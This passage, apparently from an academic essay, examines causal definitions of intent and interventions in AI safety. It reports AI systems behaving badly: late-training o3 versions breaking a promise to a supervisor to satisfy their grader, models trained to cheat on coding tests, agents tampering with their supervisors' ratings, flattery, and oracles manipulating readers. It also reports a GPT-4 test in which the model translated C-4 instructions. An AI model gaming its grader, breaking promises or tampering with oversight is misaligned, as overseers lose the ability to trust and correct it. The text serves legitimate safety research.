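To ascribe an intent, the observer has to know which goal a system has as well as whether it has one. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's charger stands beside a radiator. The description "it heads for warmth" predicts the same five moves, with the same probabilities, as "it heads for the charger". Bayes' rule compares the two goals as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{charger}\mid\text{moves})}{P(\text{warmth}\mid\text{moves})}=\frac{P(\text{charger})}{P(\text{warmth})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{moves}\mid\text{charger})}{P(\text{moves}\mid\text{warmth})}$$

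The last fraction is 1 for as long as the charger and the radiator are in the same place, so even after years of watching, the observer will still favour whichever goal she favoured at the start. The triangle's path caused the same problem temporarily. For about 16 steps, its route was equally consistent with heading for any of three of the four balloons, and the test couldn't distinguish between them until the routes to them diverged.

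Intended effects and side effects often occur together in this way. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. A desire for the money predicts the fire, but so does a desire to wreck the car. If Bob could have wrecked the car more easily with a hammer, his choice of fire would be evidence that wrecking the car was not his goal. If he could only burn the garage or leave it alone, his behaviour would fit both goals equally well.

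A related problem remains even if the observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes this assumption and proves that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal, given suitable beliefs. The observer can always credit the system with believing that any other behaviour would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank it below a sensible one. The test of Orseau and colleagues excludes absurd goals because it gives less weight to long descriptions, not because the behaviour rules them out.

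*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks a system's internal dynamics instead of comparing predictions. It treats a system as an agent if one can consistently read its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. But McGregor and colleagues point out that there is usually more than one such reading.

Adding some causal knowledge narrows the choice of goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better it predicts decisions than random guessing does, and they define the score within a causal model. For a single decision D made on the basis of an observation S, it is

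$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\text{goal}}(D\mid S)\big]-\log\frac{1}{\text{number of options}}$$

where P_goal is the best-fitting prediction for an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence. A mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum. If a system can't affect a goal, its score for that goal is zero.

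Bob therefore can't have burned his garage to change the weather. But the fire causes both the insurance payment and the loss of the car, so each of these goals gets the maximum score of 0.69. The measure excludes goals that Bob can't influence but doesn't distinguish his reason for acting from a side effect.

Another way to avoid interventions is to take intention as a primitive notion, without defining it. Ward and colleagues note that this is usual in logics of belief, desire and intention, which computer scientists use to reason about software agents. Such a logic has rules for how an agent's intentions fit with its beliefs, but the rules don't determine whether a trained neural network has a particular intention. One exception is Cohen and Levesque's 1990 work, which defines intention within a logic of goals and beliefs. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it justifiably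 believes will bring the outcome about. To apply this definition to a neural network, one would still have to identify the network's goals and beliefs.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The causal approach starts with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to causal models and the utilities it assigns to outcomes. In their definition, the agent intends its action to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good when the variable is held at the value the chosen action would give it.

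Ward and colleagues build on this to define intended outcomes. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the fire costs him 4, and he doesn't care about Alice's car.

| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| The insurer pays in any case | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |
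| Alice's car is destroyed in any case | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |

Two goals that predicted the same fire can be distinguished by supposing that each outcome was guaranteed. If the insurer paid in any case, Bob would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would have no reason to call off the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

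In symbols, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The main condition for intending the outcomes that π gives to a set of variables Y is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where the right side is the expected utility of π̂ when the variables in Y have the values that π would have given them. The full definition can fix them in some circumstances and not in others.

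An agent may also act for several reasons at once. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his relative Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die in any case, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Fixing one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. Both definitions therefore count several outcomes as intended together if fixing all of them removes the reason to act but fixing only some doesn't. This last requirement excludes Alice's car, since fixing the insurance payment alone removes Bob's reason to act.

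The definition also treats the means to a goal as intended. A robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on, since it would not resist if it were going to stay on anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that intent and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to utility.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also propose that, of the values a variable could take, the agent intends the best one it considers possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death. Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. Suppose some users of a recommender fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender a higher utility than any other outcome. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, the recommender intends people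 to watch only in their sleep, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends them to watch in the cases where they do so because of its choice of content.

Both definitions depend on which variables and alternatives the modeller includes. In a well-known puzzle, a woman diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she intended the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, and that she intended the death if a single variable covers both. In another example, a man takes a job that pays \$1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. He intended both effects if his alternative was no job, but only to impress her if it was another job with the same pay.

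### Watching for a change of policy

Applying this definition directly requires knowing an agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues call intent in this sense *subjective*, and it can differ from what the facts suggest. If a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he didn't intend that death, because he didn't know whom he was hitting.

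Because beliefs are hard to read off a neural network, Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural* intent. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would adopt a different policy if that outcome were fixed in advance, again provided that no unnecessary outcomes are fixed. The observer has to know what policy the system would adopt in each modified version of its environment, but not what it believes or values.

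This follows an earlier proposal by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering Agents*, which introduced the definition of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. They object that Orseau and colleagues' test considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly might pass as an agent that wants to stop the water. The rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price.

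Sometimes the adaptation happens in the process that made the system. A thermostat will not change its behaviour if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends.

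Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intent agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises expected utility under every intervention on its environment. It must also keep its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

For the proof, suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when the outcome is fixed, but has no subjective intent to cause it. Then π̂ earns less with the outcome fixed than π earns normally. Fixing the outcome at the value that π produces doesn't change what π earns, so π is still better and an optimal agent wouldn't have switched. Conversely, if there is subjective intent, π̂ is at least as good as π once the outcome is fixed. An optimal agent switches if π̂ is better, and the second condition makes it switch if the two are equal. Without that condition, Bob might burn the garage even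 with the insurance guaranteed if he lost nothing by setting the fire, and an observer would miss his intent.

Few real systems are optimal under every intervention. If one is, its behaviour also reveals much about its beliefs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers a causal model from how a policy responds to interventions. But the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved still apply in a changed environment that nobody has tried.

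### A coin, a banana and an explosive

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that wants the coin behaves identically to one that wants to reach the end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it ran past the coin to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by their definition it intended to get the coin. Strictly speaking, putting a coin within reach makes it easy to collect but doesn't guarantee that the agent will have it.

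Ward and colleagues then tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of its answer changed. When a user said she might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told her to call for emergency help and not to treat herself. When she added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get her medical help.

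In another test, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but not when she had mentioned an apple. It therefore intended to make her say "banana" but not "apple".

The method failed in a case where a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that she already knew how to make C-4. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was supposedly guaranteed, a naive reading of the definition implies that it had intended to teach her to make explosives.

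Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as the driver didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have understood all along, but gave more weight to avoiding harm because the user explicitly mentioned C-4. In that case, they say, the original intent may have been real.

On either explanation, the added sentence set the outcome but was also evidence about the text and the user, just as green grass is evidence about a sprinkler. The intervention on the *input* was clean, since a prompt is easy to change, but a clean intervention on what the user *knows* would have left GPT-4's other assumptions about the situation unchanged. The ambulance sentence has the same weakness in principle, although any unwanted effect is harder to see there.

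### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of through the prompt. It studied whether models trained by reinforcement learning serve their developers and users or the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically. A model's written reasoning can contain clues, and two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal this. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

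Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They change those beliefs by training the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy might learn that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing code, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the opposite. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

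They needed two opposed beliefs because a belief about one party tends to spread to the others. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Changing one belief had changed another, as in the translation test. The model is less likely to make such inferences if the documents also state what the other party wants.

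The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature f, such as using comprehensions. If R is that rate, the gap is

$$\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit stops the measure from flattening out when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

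To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the method measured the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that version.

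They then applied the method to four successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed little. They also used documents that set honesty against finishing the task. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

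| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that meant keeping its word against the leadership's wishes. Both rates for the early version were well below their levels before the extra training, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes much of this shared effect.

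The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

Training on invented documents produces a new model, so the results apply to the original only if the training changed nothing relevant besides the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. They also warn that finding no gap may mean only that the documents failed to instil the belief. Their evidence about how reward-seeking develops comes from a single training run. The measure also does not distinguish a model that seeks its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid having its goals modified.

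Ward and colleagues' test would guarantee the model a good grade and check whether it stopped trying to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues changed what earns a good grade and checked whether the model changed its behaviour to match. Both methods check whether an intervention changes the model's behaviour, but the second doesn't require the model to be optimal and gives a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no answer.

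### Prediction in changed environments

A defender of the predictive approach can reply that all this counts only against predictions of what has already happened. A good description of a system should also predict what it will do in new surroundings. "It wants the coin" predicts that the first CoinRun agent will stop for a coin in the middle of the level, while "it wants to reach the end" predicts that it won't. Moving the coin will show which description is correct. The defender could therefore define a system's intent as the goal that best predicts its behaviour across all environments, including changed ones.

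This definition works for CoinRun, and it works for Bob as long as the environments include one where the insurer pays regardless. But it has become interventional, because it refers to what the agent would do if somebody moved the coin or guaranteed the money. As with input-output maps, writing the predictions as a function doesn't change that.

Distinguishing an intended effect from a side effect also requires environments in which one outcome is guaranteed and nothing else relevant has changed. A list of responses isn't enough to identify these environments. Each test of GPT-4 changed the prompt, so GPT-4's input-output map contains all the results, but it doesn't show which added sentence only guarantees an outcome and which also reveals that the text is about explosives. Telling them apart requires a causal model of the situation, including how the system understands it.

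*Measuring* intent is easier, because the environment sometimes changes by itself. If a storm damages Bob's garage, the insurer pays, and he puts his petrol away, the record alone is evidence that he wanted the money. The second CoinRun agent met coins all over the level in training, so an observer could also have worked out its goal from the training record. In both cases, the observer has to assume that nothing else explains the change in behaviour. If the storm also soaked Bob's petrol, his sparing the garage is only weak evidence that he wanted the money.

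Predictive scores are still useful for systems that make mistakes. The theorem linking behavioural to subjective intent assumes an optimal agent, but a language model may change its answer because of a trivial difference in wording. MacDermott and colleagues' measure still gives a positive score to a mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five. One could score each possible goal in the ordinary environment and again in environments where a particular outcome is guaranteed. Wanting the insurance money would then predict Bob's behaviour in both cases, while wanting to wreck Alice's car would no longer predict it once the insurance payout was guaranteed.

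## Can random events or an agent's own choices replace interventions?

A storm that damages Bob's garage does by chance what an experimenter would otherwise have to do. Some researchers deliberately build such chance events into AI systems, which lets them write safety conditions using only conditional probabilities. Others have tried to explain interventions in terms of decisions.

### When observing gives the same answer as intervening

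Suppose a user's opinion, O = f(D, U), depends on the post she sees, D, and everything else about her situation, U. Among users who happened to see post d, the share who support the tram is P(f(d, U) = 1 | D = d). If the owner shows everybody post d, the share is P(f(d, U) = 1). The two are equal if D is independent of U, because knowing which post a user saw then gives no information about the rest of her situation. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, adds that U must also have the same distribution whether the owner sets the posts or leaves them to the app.

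In world B, where users already hold an opinion and the app only predicts it, D and U are related, so observing gives 0.8 while intervening gives 0.5. If the app instead tosses a coin for each user, nothing about the user can affect the result. Recorded support is then 50% after either post in world B, and 80% or 20%, depending on the post, in world A, where the posts do change minds.

The coin must also affect opinions only through the post. If the app sent a message about tram fares to every user whose coin landed heads, the difference between the groups would include the effect of that message.

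A developer who makes her own app choose posts at random for some users has intervened, because a random number, instead of their reading history, now determines which posts they see. An auditor who reads the log a year later is only observing, but doesn't need to run an experiment because the randomisation has already set the posts independently of the users.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a way to give a powerful AI a simple goal, such as making paperclips, without it changing the world much in the process. Its utility is

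$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u measures success at the goal, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. Impact means the difference from a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a positive probability, they send the "on" signal down a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the gas blocking it.

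One version of R uses a list of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is a possible set of values for the whole list, then

$$R = \max_V |P(V\mid X) - P(V\mid \neg X)|$$

This formula has no do-operator. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein say that a counterfactual comparison may be better for someone interested in the causal consequences of X, but they use conditional probability for simplicity.

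The simplification is harmless only if chance alone keeps the AI off. Suppose its operators leave it off on public holidays, when the roads are empty, and run it on working days, when they are busy. Given ¬X, the roads are certainly empty. An AI that leaves the traffic alone gets an R of 1 for this fact, and one that clears the roads every working day gets 0. With the gas, the roads are equally likely to be empty whether or not the signal gets through, so an AI that leaves the traffic alone gets an R of 0.

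The gas doesn't solve every problem with the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the signal fails, the engineers will probably notice and try again. The world given ¬X then also contains an active AI. If the AI would take over in either case, the two worlds look alike and R is small. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to switch it on, which means replacing the world that would follow a blocked signal with an imagined one.

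The signal almost always gets through, so there is hardly any record of what happens when it doesn't. The AI has to estimate P(V | ¬X) from its own model of the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry that it might alter the part of itself that makes these estimates.

A low-impact AI may also be useless. The designers could lower μ until the AI does something, but it might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Another suggestion is to exempt the wanted result from the penalty. Suppose the AI gives stock market advice, a random message replaces the advice if the AI is off, and the owners announce a success if their money grows tenfold. R then compares only worlds in which they make the announcement, so it does not penalize the AI for making them rich.

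This can undo the randomisation. Suppose the economy booms in half of all years, and random advice succeeds 3 times in 1,000 in a boom and once in 1,000 otherwise. Without the AI, 75% of successes happen in a boom. If the AI's advice always succeeds, only 50% of its successes happen in a boom. The AI gets an R of 0.25 even though it hasn't affected the economy, and it could reduce this to 0 by making booms more common. Another version in the paper avoids this problem by having the advice name one of a thousand stocks, with the owners announcing a success if that stock beats all the others. A random choice then succeeds once in 1,000 whatever the economy does.

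Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still call a formal definition of low impact elusive.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that can only answer questions. It can still influence people through its answers, for example by forecasting a bank's collapse and so causing a run on the bank. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

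After each answer, a random event E, called an erasure, occurs with some small probability. If it does, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the true value F and scores the answer o against it. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. With a score of −(F − o)², the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure:

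$$o = \mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$$

The answer can't affect F when nobody sees it, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Because answers are erased at random, the expected value of F given that the answer was erased equals the expected value of F if somebody deliberately hid it. If the operators instead hid answers only during recessions, the oracle would learn to forecast profits in a recession.

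Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The trained oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, as intended.

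The oracle therefore forecasts a world that its readers don't live in. This is useful for warnings, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but less useful for predicting next year's actual profit.

The design fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic scoring. Its answers are also useful only if people would do what the question asks about even when the answer stays hidden. For example, the oracle can't be used to predict whether a drug will work unless somebody would test the drug without seeing the prediction.

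A less obvious failure occurs when, after an erasure, people ask another oracle the same question and read its answer. The original oracle's best answer then describes a world shaped by the second answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. The erasure must hide the answer and change nothing else, the same condition that the coin toss for the tram posts had to meet.

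*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. An edit to a model replaces the random event, so the design is openly interventional. Because no real erasures occur to check the model, the forecast depends on whether the model correctly describes what happens when nobody reads the answer.

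### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use chance at every step of training in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent learns from a supervisor's ratings but can tamper with them before receiving them. In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating for the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the ratings can raise its own rating. Under *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

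Suppose an agent can do its task, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action rated | Average rating, ordinary training | Average rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

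Ordinary training teaches the agent to press the button. Under decoupled approval, both ratings rise by 5, so the task is still rated 1 point higher than pressing the button.

The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the supervisor's true rating of action k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the change to the agent's settings that makes k more likely. The average training step is proportional to

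$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,g(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,g(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[g(k)]$$

The last term can be split into two averages because the agent draws the rated action independently of the action it takes. The average of g(k) is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The tampering therefore drops out. An unriggable learning process must keep the agent from shifting what it expects to learn, but here the agent may shift the ratings if it shifts them all equally.

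Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw, stores the feedback. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value was ever off by more than 10. "Approval" in the table means the agent maximised an immediate rating that took later consequences into account.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
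|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. Agents that optimize only the immediate rating tamper when they come across a block but don't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one case to the rate of the agent that had no reason to tamper. That agent presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was unusually reliable.

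The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own ratings. A chatbot might flatter its supervisor in a way that makes her approve of flattery. If the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, an agent that pressed it half the time would receive an average of 5 for pressing and 1 for the task, and would learn to press. If the agent pressed it 5% of the time, pressing would average only 0.5. Decoupling can therefore still work if such actions are rare when training begins.

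The program's random numbers make the rated action independent of the action taken. They don't determine how tampering affects the ratings, so the designer has to make a causal assumption about that, even though the formula contains only averages.

### Variables that don't respond to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, try to define causes and interventions from more basic ideas. They object that Pearl takes interventions as given, when recognising an intervention often requires knowing what causes what. Suppose someone tests whether feeling wealthy makes people happy by giving a woman a large sum that she knows is stolen. If the theft bothers her, the gift affects her happiness directly as well as through her wealth, so it isn't a clean intervention on wealth.

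They start instead with two concepts from decision theory, the acts a person can choose and the possible states of the world. An act and a state together determine what happens. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in each possible state, it has the same value whichever act the person chooses.

For the news app's owner, the acts are the two posts, and the state is the kind of user she is dealing with.

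| Kind of user | Opinion after the post for the tram | Opinion after the post against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | For | For |
| Opponent | Against | Against |
| Follower | For | Against |
| Contrarian | Against | For |

"The post does not influence the opinion" now means that followers and contrarians are impossible. World B has only supporters and opponents. World A could have 60% followers, 20% supporters and 20% opponents.

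Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a variable is unresponsive to a decision, its probability doesn't depend on the decision. The converse is false. Someone who bets on a fair coin wins half the time whether she chooses heads or tails, but on any given toss her choice decides whether she wins. Similarly, in a town with equal numbers of followers and contrarians, posts change what individuals do but have no average effect. Unresponsiveness rules out these individual changes too, so it is stricter than having no average effect.

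They then define causes and clean interventions from the same ideas. Suppose a doctor's recommendation affects a patient's recovery only through whether the patient takes the drug. In any state where the recommendation would not change whether the patient takes the drug, it would not change the recovery either, so they count taking the drug as a cause of recovery with respect to the doctor's decision. A decision is a clean intervention on a variable if it can set that variable to any value or leave it alone, and affects everything else only through that variable.

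All causal claims then depend on a set of decisions. In one of their examples, a person could believe that sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to a decision to change an embryo's chromosomes, but not with respect to a decision to operate at birth. Claims about changing a user's preferences could also be more precise if they specified how the preferences are changed, since showing her different films for a year and talking to her for an hour may have different effects on what she does.

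The table doesn't use the do-operator, but each row gives what a user would think after each of two posts, and she sees only one. Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that asking what she would have thought after the other post is a counterfactual question, and assume that decision makers find such questions easy to answer. That may be reasonable for a smoker deciding whether to quit. But if an auditor and a technology company disagree about whether posts change minds, they will also disagree about which rows are possible.

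### Recording how each value arose

A *regime indicator* is a variable that records whether a quantity was set from outside or arose on its own. The statistician Philip Dawid uses them to express causal claims as statements about probability. For the app, let F = 1 if the owner shows everyone the post supporting the tram, F = 0 if she shows everyone the post opposing it, and F = ∅ if she leaves the choice to the app.

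| Regime | Post seen | Support in world A | Support in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = ∅ | For | 80% | 80% |
| F = 1 | For | 80% | 50% |
| F = ∅ | Against | 20% | 20% |
| F = 0 | Against | 20% | 50% |

"The post does not influence the opinion" then means that O is independent of F. This is true in world B, where support is 50% in every regime, but not in world A. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) similarly describes an ineffective treatment as one whose outcome has the same distribution whether people receive the treatment or a placebo.

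A different independence tells the auditor whether she can trust the ordinary record:

$$O \perp\!\!\!\perp F \mid D$$

In words, once we know which post a user saw, the probability of her opinion doesn't depend on whether the owner or the app chose the post. This is true in world A, where intervening would also give the observed 80% and 20%, but false in world B.

These are the best examples so far of causal claims stated purely in terms of probabilities. If a log contains a column for F and all three regimes have occurred, anyone can check both claims by counting. A defender of correlational definitions might argue that adding this column is all her definitions needed.

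But for the entries in that column to be correct, the regimes must differ only in how users came to see their post, and the numbers in the column can't guarantee that. Suppose the owner shows everyone the post for the tram in the week when the council cuts fares, and the post against it in an ordinary week. Support could differ between the weeks even if the posts have no effect. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, acknowledges this and treats external manipulation as "an undefined primitive", which people understand well enough even though philosophers argue about it.

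The indicator F is also not a random variable like the others, because the person who chooses its value doesn't assign it a probability. In some of his proofs, Dawid treats several indicators as independent of one another, as if they were random. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that this breaks the rules of his own framework, though his conclusions still hold.

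The same device applies to definitions of reward hacking that compare policies. If F records which policy the developer installed, the expected return of policy π can be written as E[R | F = π], an ordinary conditional average. But if she runs the old watering policy in spring and the new one in summer, the averages also reflect the weather, and if she never runs a policy, she has no returns to average. Recording the policy therefore helps her measure its return, but she still wants to know what return would follow from installing it.

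Regime indicators leave some questions out by design. The town of followers and contrarians satisfies "O is independent of F" because the condition depends only on probabilities. In his 2014 paper, Dawid separates conclusions that depend only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment from those that depend on how one person's outcomes under different treatments are related. He considers it misleading to draw conclusions of the second kind, because no data can settle them. But he accepts that some counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable when a court asks what caused a particular outcome. The EU's test for manipulation raises a question of this kind, because it depends on whether a person would otherwise have taken a decision.

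### An agent's probabilities for its own acts

Dawid's undefined primitive and Heckerman and Shachter's acts both rely on our understanding of what it is to do something. Peter Menzies and Huw Price based a philosophical theory on this understanding in 1993. According to their *agency theory of causation*, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

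The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the agency theory of causation, which uses *agent probabilities*. An agent probability is the probability of B given A, supposing the agent freely brings about A. A low barometer reading makes a storm more probable, because low air pressure causes both. For someone who moves the needle herself, the reading is no longer evidence about the weather, so on this theory the reading doesn't cause the storm.

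"The post does not influence the opinion" then means that a person choosing the post would expect the same opinion whichever post she chose. This definition uses no do-operator or causal graph.

The news app shows why this can work. In world B, 80% of users whose reading history favours the tram support it, whichever post they see. An agent who knows a user's history when she chooses a post has already accounted for everything she bases her choice on, so she learns nothing more about the user from that choice. For an onlooker who doesn't know the history, the choice is evidence about the user's opinion. The agent's probabilities match the result the auditor got by adjusting for logged inputs.

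However, a free act isn't enough to replace an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and freely sets the barometer to match. Her settings will still predict storms. One could require the act to be unrelated to any other cause of the storm, but that requirement has little to do with freedom, and it leaves another problem. Suppose a doctor freely gives some patients a useless drug, and they recover faster simply because someone is treating them. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the doctor acted freely, because her act affected the patients by a route other than the drug.

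Critics have also called the theory circular, because bringing something about is already causing it. Menzies and Price replied by comparing causation to colour. A child learns what "looks red" means by seeing red things, without a definition. Similarly, we learn what "bringing something about" means by doing one thing and so achieving another, so we don't need the general concept of cause first.

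Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, thinks this reply works as an account of how people learn the concept. He concedes that it would fail as an account of what causation consists of, because agency would then be a special case of the thing it was supposed to explain. He now prefers to ask why we came to think and talk in causal terms. A theorist can use causal words to answer that question, provided the people she describes didn't need them to begin thinking and talking that way.

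The philosopher James Woodward does not try to define causation in non-causal terms. He defines an intervention on A as a change that affects B, if at all, only through A, whether or not humans are involved. This definition explicitly uses causal terms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it can still be informative because it connects one causal claim with others that we can test separately.

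### Is an intervention just a choice?

The experimenter with the barometer made a choice that wasn't an intervention in the required sense. The unstable gas can serve as an intervention without anyone making a choice. When it blocks the signal to the low-impact AI, it separates the AI's effects from everything else just as well as an engineer with a random number table could. An event can do this, whether or not an agent chose it, if it meets two causal conditions. It must be unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and it must affect the outcome by only one route.

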